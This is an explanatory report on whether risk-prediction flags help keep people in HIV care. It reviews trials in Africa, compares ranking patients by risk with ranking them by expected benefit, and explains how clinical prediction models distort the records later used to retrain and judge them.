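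The trial had little chance of success on its main outcome. Kohler and colleagues planned it to detect a rise in retention of 14% to 17%, but patients at the comparison clinics already came within 30 days for about 92% of appointments, which left no room for a rise that large. The patients had also agreed to join a study and knew that researchers were following them, so they may have kept appointments more reliably than most patients. Attendance could still have improved, since 37% of them missed at least one appointment during the year.

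The tool may not have given staff much new information. A nurse at any of the 24 clinics could see that a patient had missed a visit or had a high viral load, and the comparison clinics offered many of the same kinds of support. The main exception was the systematic check for depression. A flag that points staff to problems they already know about and services they already offer is unlikely to change much.

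The tool did make care lighter for some patients. Patients at the clinics that used it were more likely to get quick medicine pick-ups, and those clinics scheduled about 5% fewer appointments. Kohler and colleagues suggest that staff felt more comfortable offering the quicker service to young people after a formal check. This use of risk scores gets less attention than finding people in danger, but it saves patients bus fare. The change was small, though, and staff gave long gaps between appointments about equally often in both groups. The trial is reassuring about lighter care but doesn't prove it safe, because the confidence interval allows for up to a fifth more missed visits with the tool.

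In Lesotho, a package that combined software advice for nurses with extra services for patients seemed to keep more people in care. *Integrating clinical decision support and mobile health for differentiated HIV service delivery* (Tschumi, Lerotholi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,770 adults at 18 rural clinics for two years. At some clinics, software advised nurses when to test a patient's viral load, what to do about a high result and how many months of medicine to give. Patients there could also choose text messages, advice by phone and longer supplies of medicine. Nurses at the other clinics used the software only to keep records.

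After two years, 4.6% of patients had left care with the package, compared with 7.1% without it. The main outcome, the share of people still in care with a suppressed virus, was 77.9% with the package and 74.3% without it. That difference could have been due to chance, and new national treatment guidelines introduced during the trial may have narrowed it.

Nobody can tell which part of the package kept people in care. It can't have been the list of patients who were at least two months overdue, the feature most like a risk flag, because study staff had that list in both groups. The longer supplies of medicine are an obvious candidate. Tschumi and colleagues suggest that simpler programmes might be a better use of money while HIV funding is short.

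Haitian clinics have tried InfoPlus Adherence, a package that includes a risk prediction. *Patient and health worker perspectives on quality of HIV care and treatment* describes how an alert rates each patient's risk of treatment failure as high, medium or low, and staff use the rating to guide a short counselling session. Comparing the package with ordinary care would again measure the combined effect of the alert and the counselling.

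### What the calls achieved in western Kenya

The AMPATH pilot gives some idea of what the phone calls achieved, though it can't measure the effect of flagging. As in the Zurich trial, people who answer the phone may be more likely to come anyway, so it is fairer to compare everyone staff tried to call with everyone they didn't. About 38% of the patients they tried to call came back on time (43% of those they reached and 29% of the rest), compared with 32% of those they didn't try to call. If the two groups were otherwise alike, that is one extra on-time visit for every 17 patients staff tried to call, similar to the better results from hospital trials.

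The flagged patients who got calls may have differed from those who didn't. Hogan explained that some got no call because staff and airtime were limited, and nothing suggests that these patients were chosen at random. If the clinics with enough staff to make the calls also had shorter queues, their patients would have been more likely to come even without a call. Staff may also have skipped patients whose phone numbers no longer worked, who are probably among the hardest to keep in care. Both would make calls look more effective than they are. But outreach workers may have started with the patients who worried them most, which would hide some of the benefit.

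The reported odds ratios point towards that last possibility. Hogan reported that the odds of returning on time were 1.77 times as high for patients whom staff reached as for those they didn't call, whereas the raw percentages give an odds ratio of 1.60. For patients whom staff called but didn't reach, the reported odds ratio was 1.22, although they came back on time slightly less often than patients who got no call. Most likely, the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, and staff had tended to call people who were less likely to come. An unanswered call may also have worked as a reminder, since some of these patients got messages that they didn't reply to.

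aidsmap describes the odds ratio of 1.77 as a 77% higher return rate. The rate itself was about a third higher, 43% compared with 32%.

Most flagged patients whom staff reached by phone still did not come on time. The standard was strict, and even among unflagged patients 38% missed it. But a phone call seems to remove only some of what keeps people away. Hogan also asked whether patients wanted these calls or would have preferred something else.

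### The trials to come

AMPATH's own randomised trial should give a much better answer. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Data Science and Qualitative Research for Decision Support in the HIV Care*, it covers 30 clinics and about 80,000 patients. The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which five or six more clinics, in random order, start using lists of the patients most likely to miss their next appointment each month for six months. Until then, each clinic continues its usual care, which already includes phone calls or home visits after a missed appointment and, at some clinics, a call the day before an appointment.

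Syfrah (2024), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists January 2026 as the end of main data collection and October 2026 as the expected end of the study. The researchers do not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

The trial avoids two of the problems described above. It measures attendance among all patients at a clinic, flagged or not, so it would detect harm to unflagged patients if the lists took staff time away from them. It also measures viral suppression both among everyone who was due for a test and among those who had one. A patient who disappears therefore lowers the first rate, instead of being left out as in Positive Pathways.

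The trial stops measuring eight weeks after the last clinics start, so it can show whether people come to their next few appointments but not whether they stay in treatment for years. The researchers also allowed some changes to the order in which clinics start if one wasn't ready, and clinics that are ready early may be better run. A good result would show that lists plus outreach work better than usual care, but not that making the lists requires machine learning.

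*Rudi Kundini, Pamoja Kundini (RKPK)* is the protocol for a planned trial in Tanzania of economic incentives for people whom a model rates as likely to leave care. It gives no results. One phase is for adults in the Geita region who are in treatment, have had a recent viral load test and have regular access to a phone. Clinic staff will recruit them from a list of high-risk patients. Because everyone in this phase is flagged, it can show whether incentives help flagged patients, but not whether flagging helps or whether the same money would do more for patients the model rates as low risk.

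Syfrah lists an American trial that comes closer to testing the flag itself. A model identifies people with HIV who are likely to need emergency care and alerts their care managers, and the researchers compare this with care managers' usual work. But the trial concerns emergency visits, so it may provide little evidence about who stays in treatment.

### Nigeria's fall in interruptions

The trials have found small or uncertain effects, but some publications claim far larger ones. *Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy*, the review that wrongly credits the first Nigerian model with a fall in interruptions, states that the rate dropped from 58.6% to 14.2% after the model became part of the national record system. That drop of 44 percentage points would be more than three times the difference in the Siaya trial.

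In the original paper, *Predicting Treatment Interruption Among People Living With HIV in Nigeria*, both figures describe the records that the researchers used to build the model. The interruption rate was 58.6% among people who started treatment before 2017 and 14.2% among those who started between October 2019 and February 2021. Based on the paper's totals, the rate among people who started between those two periods was about 35%, so interruptions had been falling for years. The pilot began in April 2022, more than a year after the last of these patients started treatment.

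The paper doesn't credit the model with the fall, and its authors write that they have yet to assess whether the model is effective.

They don't explain the fall either. One possible cause is that people began treatment in better health. In the same records, 59% of patients at the most advanced stage of illness interrupted treatment, compared with 32% of those at the earliest stage. Better record-keeping could also have contributed, because an unrecorded refill looks like an interruption.

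### Kenya's rise and fall

Kenya's figures are harder to interpret because the model was probably in use there the whole time. In Nyagah's presentation, the monthly interruption rate started at 2.20% in July 2024, rose every month to 6.14% in January 2025, and then fell every month to 4.20% in June. Nyagah says that targeting high-risk patients "may be contributing" to the improvement after January.

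If we credit the flags with the fall, we should also blame them for the earlier rise. Palladium Kenya described risk flags as part of the national programme in 2023, and the predictions that Nyagah compared with real appointments are from July to September 2024, when the rate was climbing. The flags could explain the fall only if staff started using them much more, or much better, early in 2025, and Nyagah gives no sign of such a change.

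Whether the rate improved also depends on the starting month. It fell by 1.94 percentage points from January to June, but rose by 2.00 from the previous July to June. A rate often falls by itself after an unusual peak. With only 12 months of data, we also can't check whether interruptions peak every January, as they might if many patients travel over Christmas.

Patients who leave can also lower the rate afterwards, because once they have been gone for months, the clinic may no longer have appointments for them to miss. If many of the least reliable patients left between October and January, those who remained would have been more punctual on average, and the rate would have fallen in spring even if no patient had become more punctual.

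The American funding cuts of early 2025, which Tschumi and colleagues describe as large and unexpected, can't explain most of the rise, because 85% of it had already happened by December, when the rate reached 5.55%. But the cuts could have pushed later rates up or down. If clinics lost outreach workers and some were closed when patients came, interruptions should have increased, which would make the fall more impressive than it looks. If clinics lost data clerks instead, they may have recorded fewer of the interruptions that occurred. Clinics that closed or stopped reporting would also have dropped out of the average, and they may have had many interruptions. To tell these effects apart, we would need to know which clinics lost staff, which kept sending data and how many flagged patients each of them contacted.

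The cuts could also complicate the AMPATH trial, since the programme gets much of its money from the American government. A national disruption distorts the results of a stepped-wedge trial less than those of a before-and-after comparison, because in most months some clinics have the lists and others do not, and the disruption affects both. This advantage is smaller if the clinics that lost their outreach workers happened to be the ones that had just received a list of people to phone.

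Kenya could still find out what its national flags do by using the method from the Siaya trial, in which researchers switched the alerts off at some clinics and left the rest of the software running. The health ministry could hide the interruption flag at randomly chosen clinics for six months, keep recording the scores, and compare high-risk patients at clinics with and without the flag. If officials didn't want to hide a flag that might be helping people, they could start with a threshold comparison using existing records.

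## Why the people at highest risk may not gain most

Flags have had small or uncertain effects in trials, possibly because they direct help to people who can't benefit much from it. A risk model estimates how likely a patient is to miss a visit, but a clinic deciding whom to phone needs to know how much a call would change that likelihood.

Let Y(0) be 1 if a patient would miss her next visit without a call and 0 if she would come. Let Y(1) be the same for what she would do after a call. For patients with features x, the risk, r, and the treatment effect, τ (tau), are:

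r(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | x)

τ(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | x)

A call can't prevent more missed visits than would have happened without it, so τ(x) is never larger than r(x). But τ(x) can be far smaller, or negative if calls drive patients away. Ranking patients by r may therefore give a different order from ranking them by τ.

Suppose a clinic has time for 100 calls and must choose between two groups.

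| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a call | 60% | 25% |
| Risk with a call | 57% | 15% |
| Missed visits prevented by 100 calls | 3 | 10 |

Even if a model predicted both risks exactly, the clinic would still make every call to group A, and would prevent seven fewer missed visits than it could have. Perhaps people in group A mostly miss visits because they work in another town, while people in group B mostly forget, which a call helps with.

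Ranking by risk selects the people who benefit most if help cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If calls prevented a fifth of missed visits in both groups, 100 calls to each group would prevent 12 missed visits in group A and 5 in group B. Programmes that target by risk assume something like this, usually without testing it.

### Reminders for student aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested the assumption with students at community colleges in New York, who must renew their federal financial aid applications every year. In 2017, a randomly chosen half of 25,167 students got extra texts and emails about the deadline. The reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%.

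The researchers then used the trial data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had sent reminders to only half of the students, chosen in different ways.

| Who gets a reminder | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| The half with the largest estimated effects | 68% |
| The half chosen by a simpler rule | 75% |

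Targeting text reminders at the students most likely to miss the application deadline worked worse than choosing students at random. Text reminders work best on people who are already close to applying, and many of the students who were unlikely to apply were probably also hard to persuade. The reminders also had less effect on students who had dropped out of college.

The 68% comes from a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits people into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible, then averages thousands of such splits. The simpler rule predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder and assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a 50% chance to 60%, but a 5% chance to only about 7% and a 95% chance to about 97%, so the rule prioritises students whose predicted chance is in the middle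 of the range.

A phone call to an HIV patient may work differently, since most patients are already likely to come. When the risk of not coming is 10% to 30%, the same rule implies that patients at higher risk would gain more. In the Penn Medicine trial, automated calls helped patients with the highest predicted risk most. But the student trial shows that a clinic can't assume in advance which risk group will gain most.

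### Why benefit is hard to estimate

An analyst can estimate risk using only records of what patients did. Estimating a treatment effect also requires knowing what similar patients did without the treatment, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without it. Random assignment provides this comparison for groups, but the estimates are noisy. With the same number of patients, the margin of error for a treatment effect is about twice that for a simple risk, and the margin for a difference in effect between two equal groups is about four times that for a simple risk.

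In the calling example, a trial would need about 5,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that calls work better in group B, even with only two groups that the researchers had defined in advance. Athey and colleagues had data on more than 25,000 students and still found that their causal forest exaggerated the differences between people, which may be why the simpler rule did better.

In blood pressure treatment, choosing patients by expected benefit rather than by risk can look much more effective. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) used data on 10,672 people from two trials that randomly assigned them to a stricter or looser blood pressure target. Among people whose systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) was at least 130, the stricter target lowered the three-year risk of cardiovascular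 problems by an average of 1.65 percentage points. Among everyone a causal forest predicted would benefit, it lowered the risk by an average of 9.36 points.

These figures are hard to reconcile. The study also reports that 78.9% of people with blood pressure of at least 130 benefited. If their average gain was 9.36 points, the other 21.1% must have been harmed by about 27 points on average for the whole group to average 1.65. Either the largest gains were among people with lower blood pressure, or the method overstates the benefit. The study calls for validation.

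A clinic that ranked patients by how much they would benefit from a treatment could also neglect those at highest risk. Inoue (2025) argues in *The High-benefit Approach* that people at high risk who would gain little from one treatment should get a different one. A reminder does little for a patient who can't afford the bus to the clinic, but paying the fare may help a lot.

### Paying people to attend in Tanzania

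*Optimizing the efficiency and implementation of cash transfers to improve adherence* (Packel, Njau and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial among 530 people starting ART at four Tanzanian clinics. Some were offered about $5 or $10 a month, for up to six months, for attending their appointments. After six months, 73% of the comparison group were in care with a suppressed virus. The larger payment raised this by 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 21.5) and the smaller one by about 10.

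If the larger payment harmed nobody, 73 of every 100 people offered it would have reached viral suppression without it, 13 reached it because of the payment, and 14 did not reach it. Wei and colleagues cite the 73% as a reason to target people at greatest risk. Paying all 100 would cost up to $6,000, or about $460 for each extra person with a suppressed virus. If the clinic could pay only the 27 who would not reach suppression otherwise, the cost per extra person would fall to about $125.

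No model can reliably identify those 27 people. Wei and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.68 for predicting an unsuppressed virus, and 0.64 in a second region. Even a perfect risk model couldn't separate the 13 whom payment helps from the 14 whom it doesn't, because all 27 do badly without payment. If the 14 also have the highest risk scores, perhaps because they face problems that $10 can't solve, a clinic that pays only the few patients at highest risk would spend its money on people whom payment doesn't help.

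The trial therefore shows that paying everyone is wasteful, but not that paying only the people at highest risk would work better. To find out, researchers would have to compare the effect of payment at different levels of risk.

Njau, Katabaro and colleagues (2024) found a smaller benefit in a later trial of 1,990 people at 32 clinics, half of which offered the $10 payments (*Impact of financial incentives on viral suppression among adults initiating HIV treatment*).

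| In care with a suppressed virus | Payments | Usual care | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 90% | 86% | 5.1 points (1.1 to 9.1) |
| After 12 months, 6 months after payments ended | 85% | 81% | 4.4 points (−1.4 to 10.1) |

Even the six-month result is uncertain, because a second test, better suited to a trial with few clinics, gave a p-value of 0.06. The payments seem to have worked by keeping people in care, since in both groups about 98% of those who stayed had a suppressed virus.

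Usual care was much better than in the earlier trial, possibly in part because patients at all 32 clinics got text reminders. This left less room for improvement. By the same calculation as before, paying everyone would now cost up to about $1,200 for each extra person with a suppressed virus at six months. When usual care is better, more of the money goes to people who don't need it. That strengthens the case for targeting, but the people who might benefit are also harder to find. The effect also differed between regions, and Njau and colleagues call for research on who would benefit most.

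### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

American schools have used risk flags for longer than HIV clinics have. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each pupil in the middle grades, estimating how likely the pupil was to finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

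The predictions were good. Among roughly 215,000 pupils, 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The AUC was 0.80, well above that of the main South African HIV model. But the scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for white pupils. In groups where 80% graduated, the predicted chance was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for other pupils, so a school that started with the pupils at highest predicted risk would have reached the white pupils first.

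Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped pupils by comparing those just above and just below its cut-off. The system added a margin of about 3 percentage points to each pupil's score and applied the label if the total was still below 78.5%. Any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would be the combined effect of the label and any help that came with it.

Being labelled high risk rather than moderate risk raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). These results are compatible with a useful effect or none. The first estimate is based on only 1,888 pupils and does not compare having the system with having none. It also would not include any benefit from teachers looking at the scores and ignoring the labels.

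Schools may not have known what to do with the labels. The department advised them to attend to high-risk pupils first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department didn't specify how to act on the scores and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils got.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as spending and average test results. Each model flagged the 11% of pupils it scored lowest. Of the pupils flagged by the first model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those flagged by the second.

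Of every 1,000 pupils flagged, the full model finds 390 who won't graduate on time and the simpler one finds 320. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters. If help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, helping either group produces 50 extra graduates per 1,000. But this assumes that help raises the chance by the same amount in both groups. If it prevented one in eight failures to graduate, there would be about 49 extra graduates in the full model's group and 40 in the simpler model's. The pupils flagged by the simpler model, which uses facts about schools, had better attendance and test scores. They might also respond better to help, which would favour that model, but nobody has measured whether they do.

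Choosing whole schools also makes smaller classes and better buildings possible, and it avoids some of the stigma that targeting can cause because it singles out no pupil. The main drawback is that it overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. It works unusually well in Wisconsin because the state is so segregated. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of pupils who don't graduate, and Perdomo and colleagues caution against assuming the same of somewhere like New York City.

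HIV programmes could copy both parts of the Wisconsin study. Kenya recorded 1.12 million appointments in three months, so a comparison of patients just above and below its risk cut-offs could be far more precise than Wisconsin's. A health ministry could train one model on individual records and another only on facts about clinics and districts. Large differences between areas, like those between Nigerian states, could help a ministry decide where to send outreach workers. But individual records may matter more in HIV care than they did in Wisconsin. Within a Wisconsin school, test scores and other facts about pupils did little to predict who would graduate, whereas South African patients with two interruptions in a row were almost four times as likely to have another as patients who came on time.

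### The riskiest few or everyone

In 2026, HIV researchers began to argue openly about whether programmes should look for high-risk patients at all. *Contemporary Disengagement From Antiretroviral Therapy in the Western Cape, South Africa* (Euvrard, Keene and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 494,071 adults with HIV who had recently used public health services, 27% of whom were off treatment. Young people, men and people diagnosed in hospital were more likely to be off treatment, but most of the people off treatment belonged to none of these groups. For example, 28% of men and 26% of women were off treatment, but women made up two-thirds of all those off treatment because more women have HIV.

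In the 1980s, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. A programme that concentrates on the small group would then miss most cases.

Euvrard and colleagues conclude that targeting by such characteristics would do little for treatment coverage. Their model, which used sex, age, immune cell count at diagnosis, and when and where each person was diagnosed, had an AUC of only 0.614. They report that finding half of those off treatment would mean flagging 62% of everyone. That can't be right, because flagging 62% of people at random would find about 62% of those off treatment. The figures make sense if the calculation started with the people at lowest risk, in which case flagging the 38% at highest risk would find half. The model is weak, but better than the paper suggests. The study's own data are consistent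 with this, since adults under 35 were 30% of the total and 40% of those off treatment.

It also left out past attendance, which most HIV risk flags rely on. Euvrard and colleagues accept that a history of leaving care predicts leaving again, but point out that this history doesn't show what keeps making it hard for the patient to stay.

They make the same point about other predictors, which may stand in for failures of the health system. In a review of 28 African studies that they cite, women were at higher risk than men in six, so sex probably reflects barriers that differ from place to place. Similarly, 34% of people diagnosed in hospital were off treatment, compared with 25% of those diagnosed in ordinary primary care. One possible reason is that hospitals are bad at handing patients over to clinics. If so, flagging each of these patients would treat the hospital's failure as a trait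 of theirs, and fixing the handover would help them all. (Some of them may also have died without the database recording it, which would make them look as if they had stopped treatment.)

*Global DSD Research collaborative* (2026), the International AIDS Society's slides from a research meeting that June, advises programmes to improve care for everyone rather than "over-invest in increasingly complex risk models". People under 25 have about 1.5 times the usual risk of leaving treatment but are 6% of adults with HIV in the Western Cape. According to the slides, a measure for everyone could therefore be about 91% less effective per person than one for under-25s and still have the same overall impact.

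The calculation leaves out cost. The universal measure would have to reach about 17 times as many people, so it would be equally good value only if it cost about 94% less per person. Longer prescriptions or better opening hours might be that cheap, but home visits wouldn't be.

Some universal changes save money. The slides also report on 428,926 South Africans with prescriptions for six or twelve months. In both groups, 91% to 92% of patients stayed in care, though those with twelve-month prescriptions needed only one clinic visit a year instead of two. Staff may have given the longer prescriptions to patients they expected to do well, but if the result holds, these prescriptions would free up time for patients who need more help.

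Wei and colleagues argue that when resources are scarce, programmes must direct them to the people at greatest risk. A clinic with one outreach worker can't phone everyone, and without a list of high-risk patients the worker will choose by some other method, which may be worse. In the English hospital pilot, some staff seemed to skip patients with unfamiliar names. Euvrard and colleagues themselves call a focus on high-risk groups efficient for individuals, and object only when it comes at the expense of everyone else.

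Risk scores are most useful for ruling out people who would gain little from a call. In Kenya's low-risk band, 1% of appointments led to an interruption, so calls could prevent at most 10 interruptions per 1,000 appointments. In the high-risk band, the rate was 8%, so calls would prevent that many if they stopped one interruption in eight. But among patients at moderate or high risk, the score doesn't show whom a call would help.

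The harm from an interruption also varies. The slides describe 24,793 interruptions in the Western Cape. People whose immune systems had once been badly weakened were soon at risk of serious illness after an interruption, while others stayed at fairly low risk for longer. In the calling example, if a missed visit did four times as much harm in group A as in group B, preventing 3 missed visits in group A would avert more harm than preventing 10 in group B.

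Clinics could learn which patients benefit from calls without making more calls. In the western Kenya pilot, staff called only about half of the 12,696 flagged patients. If the programme had chosen that half at random, it could have compared the effect of calls in different groups, using more than twice as many patients as the two-group trial would need.

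## How flags distort the records used to judge them

Suppose the nurse phones the 23-year-old woman a week before her next visit, and she comes on time. Anyone checking the model against the clinic's records will count her flag as a false alarm, even if she came because of the call.

To judge or retrain the model, an analyst needs to know what would have happened without the flag, but the records show only what happened after staff acted on it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, call the difference "performative bias". In the thousand-patient clinic, 40% of flagged patients would miss their next visit without a call and 20% miss it with one, so the bias is −20 percentage points. Boeken and colleagues prove that the 40% can't be calculated from features and outcomes recorded while the flag is in use, because quite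 different risks without a call could produce identical records.

The bias can be large. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose alerts prompt preventive treatment. When alerts made treatment 16 percentage points more likely, the observed positive predictive value was about 65% too low and the observed sensitivity about 40% too low, even though the model's ranking of patients had not worsened. A true positive predictive value of 40% would have appeared as 14%.

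### Retraining removes flags that help

Suppose the clinic flags anyone with a predicted risk of missing a visit of 25% or more, each patient has one visit a quarter, and an analyst retrains the model every quarter on the previous quarter's records. The first model, trained before anyone made calls, correctly predicts a 40% risk for the 100 high-risk patients. Staff phone them, and 20 miss their visits. The retrained model therefore predicts a 20% risk, so the clinic no longer flags these patients, staff stop calling them, and 40 miss their visits the next quarter.

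| Quarter | Predicted risk | Flag and call | Missed visits among the 100 | All missed visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 | 110 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 | 130 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 | 110 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40 | 130 |

If nobody had retrained the model, missed visits would have stayed at 110 a quarter. Retraining raises the average to 120, which cancels half the benefit of the calls. Retraining on all the records since the start, including one quarter before the calls, slows the cycle but doesn't end it. The clinic would flag the 100 patients for four quarters, leave them unflagged for one, and from then on flag them in three of every four quarters.

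Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out when retrained predictions end up alternating between two values. They assume that staff do more as the predicted risk rises, which lowers the actual risk. Under that assumption, one prediction comes true when staff act on it. The alternation occurs if, near that prediction, raising the predicted risk by one percentage point lowers the actual risk by one percentage point or more. The effect was too weak for that in the earlier example where support rose smoothly, but a flag threshold is an extreme case because support jumps there.

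Liley and colleagues compare the problem to flu vaccination. If most people get vaccinated because flu is dangerous, flu looks rare in the new records, and a model trained on them may make the vaccine seem unnecessary.

The analysis assumes new patients in every round. But HIV patients return for care, and if calls improve a patient's attendance record, her risk score can fall even when the model isn't retrained.

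Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated model retraining with the records of 130,000 intensive care patients from two hospital systems. In one simulation, doctors used a model that predicts death, and 5% of its correct warnings prevented the death. After one retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of about 39%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% in the published study, which puts this example at the top of the range.

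Prevented deaths may account for only part of the fall. The simulation also assumes that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe die of neglect. If one patient in ten would die without the model, using it prevents four or five deaths per 1,000 patients and causes about four. The patients who die of neglect have low scores, so their deaths make it much harder to catch 90% of deaths without flagging a great many survivors.

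One model can also distort the records used for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model to prevent kidney injury, again with 5% of correct warnings preventing the injury. They then built a separate model to predict death, and its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. Calls that keep HIV patients in care would likewise change the records used for a later model of viral suppression.

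Retraining is still useful when conditions change for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893 over six years. When a deployed model becomes less accurate, an analyst has to work out whether patients have changed or the flags are working. Retraining on recent records is the right response only if patients have changed.

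### Retraining keeps flags that harm

If staff treat the 100 flagged patients worse and 60 of them miss their visits, the retrained model predicts a 60% risk. The patients stay flagged and staff treat them the same way, so 60 miss their visits again, and from then on the model is perfectly calibrated for this group. Retraining on outcomes tends to keep flags that cause missed visits and remove flags that prevent them.

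It can also make a mistake permanent. Suppose another group has a true risk of 20%, but gaps in the old records lead the first model to predict 30%. Staff see the flag and scold these patients, and 30% of them miss their visits. Every later model will also predict 30%. If the first model had correctly predicted 20%, staff would not have scolded these patients, and every later model would have predicted 20%.

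The harm is harder to see when patients leave for good. In data with one row per visit, a woman who never returns adds only one missed visit, while a woman who stays adds a row every time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a general form of this loop, in which decisions shrink a group's share of the training data until, in extreme cases, the group disappears.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the harmful cycle with 31,269 intensive care records. In the simulation, when the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, doctors who trusted it switched to palliative care, and the patient died. The researchers set the first model's threshold to flag 20% of survivors. With repeated updates, the share of survivors flagged kept rising on a separate set of untouched records, but the AUC stayed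 stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order.

The hospital in this simulation wouldn't have noticed the rise in false alarms, because its records counted the wrongly flagged patients as correct predictions of death. The researchers reset the threshold after every update to keep the false positive rate at 20%, but they measured that rate on the same records. Training only on the past year's data, which is often good advice when patients or record systems change, was among the worst ways to update. Keeping the original training data slowed the rise, as did doctors' scepticism. The simulation assumes that a patient dies whenever doctors trust a false alarm, which is far harsher than anything likely in an HIV clinic, where most patients would come back despite a scolding.

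### Why fairness measures shift

Auditors often check whether a model is equally accurate for different groups. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a model can pass this check before deployment and fail it afterwards, even if the patients haven't changed, because staff make different decisions once they use the model.

A hypothetical clinic has 500 patients who speak English and 500 who don't. Both groups have the risks from the earlier example, and the model flags 100 patients in each. Staff then phone only the English speakers, as some staff did in the hospital pilot in England.

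| | Either group before calls | English speakers, phoned | Other patients, not phoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed visits | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Share flagged | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged patients who missed the visit | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Patients who attended but had a flag | 14% | 18% | 14% |
| Patients who missed the visit but had no flag | 50% | 67% | 50% |

The model now looks less accurate for English speakers on all three measures, although only they got help. An auditor who adjusted the model to equalise these figures would be correcting the wrong problem.

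Mishler and Dalmasso prove that the share of patients flagged stays the same as long as the patients don't change, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. In HIV care, even this share would soon change. After a few quarters of calls, English speakers would have better attendance histories, and the model would flag fewer of them.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend comparing groups on the risk they would face without the intervention. In the example, that risk is 40% for flagged patients in both groups, before and after deployment, but someone has to estimate it.

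### Recording who was contacted

The simplest remedy is to record every call, so that analysts know which outcomes staff may have changed. They could then leave those patients out of the training data or add a variable that marks them. Vaid and colleagues tried both and recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

A model trained without the patients whom staff phoned is trained only on those they didn't phone, some of whom had no working number. Adding a variable for the calls can backfire too, as Ansari and colleagues point out. Staff phone the people they worry about, so a model may associate calls with trouble and predict a higher risk for everyone who gets one. Still, the other corrections depend on records of these calls, and Vaid and colleagues warn that without such records a model's true effect may be impossible to measure.

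### Predicting the risk without a flag

The model could instead keep predicting what would happen if nobody used it, which Boeken and colleagues call the baseline prediction. In an HIV clinic, this is the risk under usual care, including the reminders that everyone gets. The easiest method is never to retrain the first model, but it will become outdated as treatment guidelines, travel and clinic hours change.

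Ansari and colleagues correct the accuracy figures with an estimate of what the treatment does. The corrected positive predictive value is:

P(D | A) − CE(M) ÷ P(A)

Here P(D | A) is the observed rate of the bad outcome among flagged patients, P(A) is the share of patients flagged, and CE(M) is the model's effect on the outcome rate among all patients. In the thousand-patient clinic, the flags lead to 100 calls, each of which lowers the called patient's risk by 20 points, so CE(M) is −0.02. The corrected value is 0.20 + 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 40%, which matches the flagged patients' risk without the calls.

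But this correction requires the analyst to already know that a call lowers the risk by 20 points. If the analyst had estimated 10 points instead, the corrected value would be 30%. The method also assumes that each patient gets only one prediction and that flags affect outcomes only through the recorded treatment. In HIV care, however, scores change from visit to visit, and a nurse's tone may matter as much as whether she phones.

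### Hiding some flags at random

A programme can also hide the flags of a few randomly chosen patients, called a hold-out set, and retrain the model only on them. If the thousand-patient clinic hid the flag for 20 of the 100 high-risk patients, about eight of the 20 would miss their visits. The retrained model would predict a risk of about 40%, and the other 80 would still get their calls. Hiding the 20 flags would lead to four extra missed visits a quarter, compared with an average of ten if the flag repeatedly appears and disappears.

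Twenty patients are too few to rely on, because there is about a one in 20 chance that no more than four of them would miss their visits, and the retrained model would then wrongly drop the flag. A national programme could hide a much smaller share of its flags and get a far more precise estimate. Hiding some flags would also show whether flagging works, as in the Positive Pathways trial.

In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) compare three ways of choosing the hold-out set. Choosing individuals at random gives the most representative data. Choosing whole clinics gives everyone at a clinic the same care, but a few clinics may not represent the country. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and in HIV care they would probably be the ones who get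 on well with staff.

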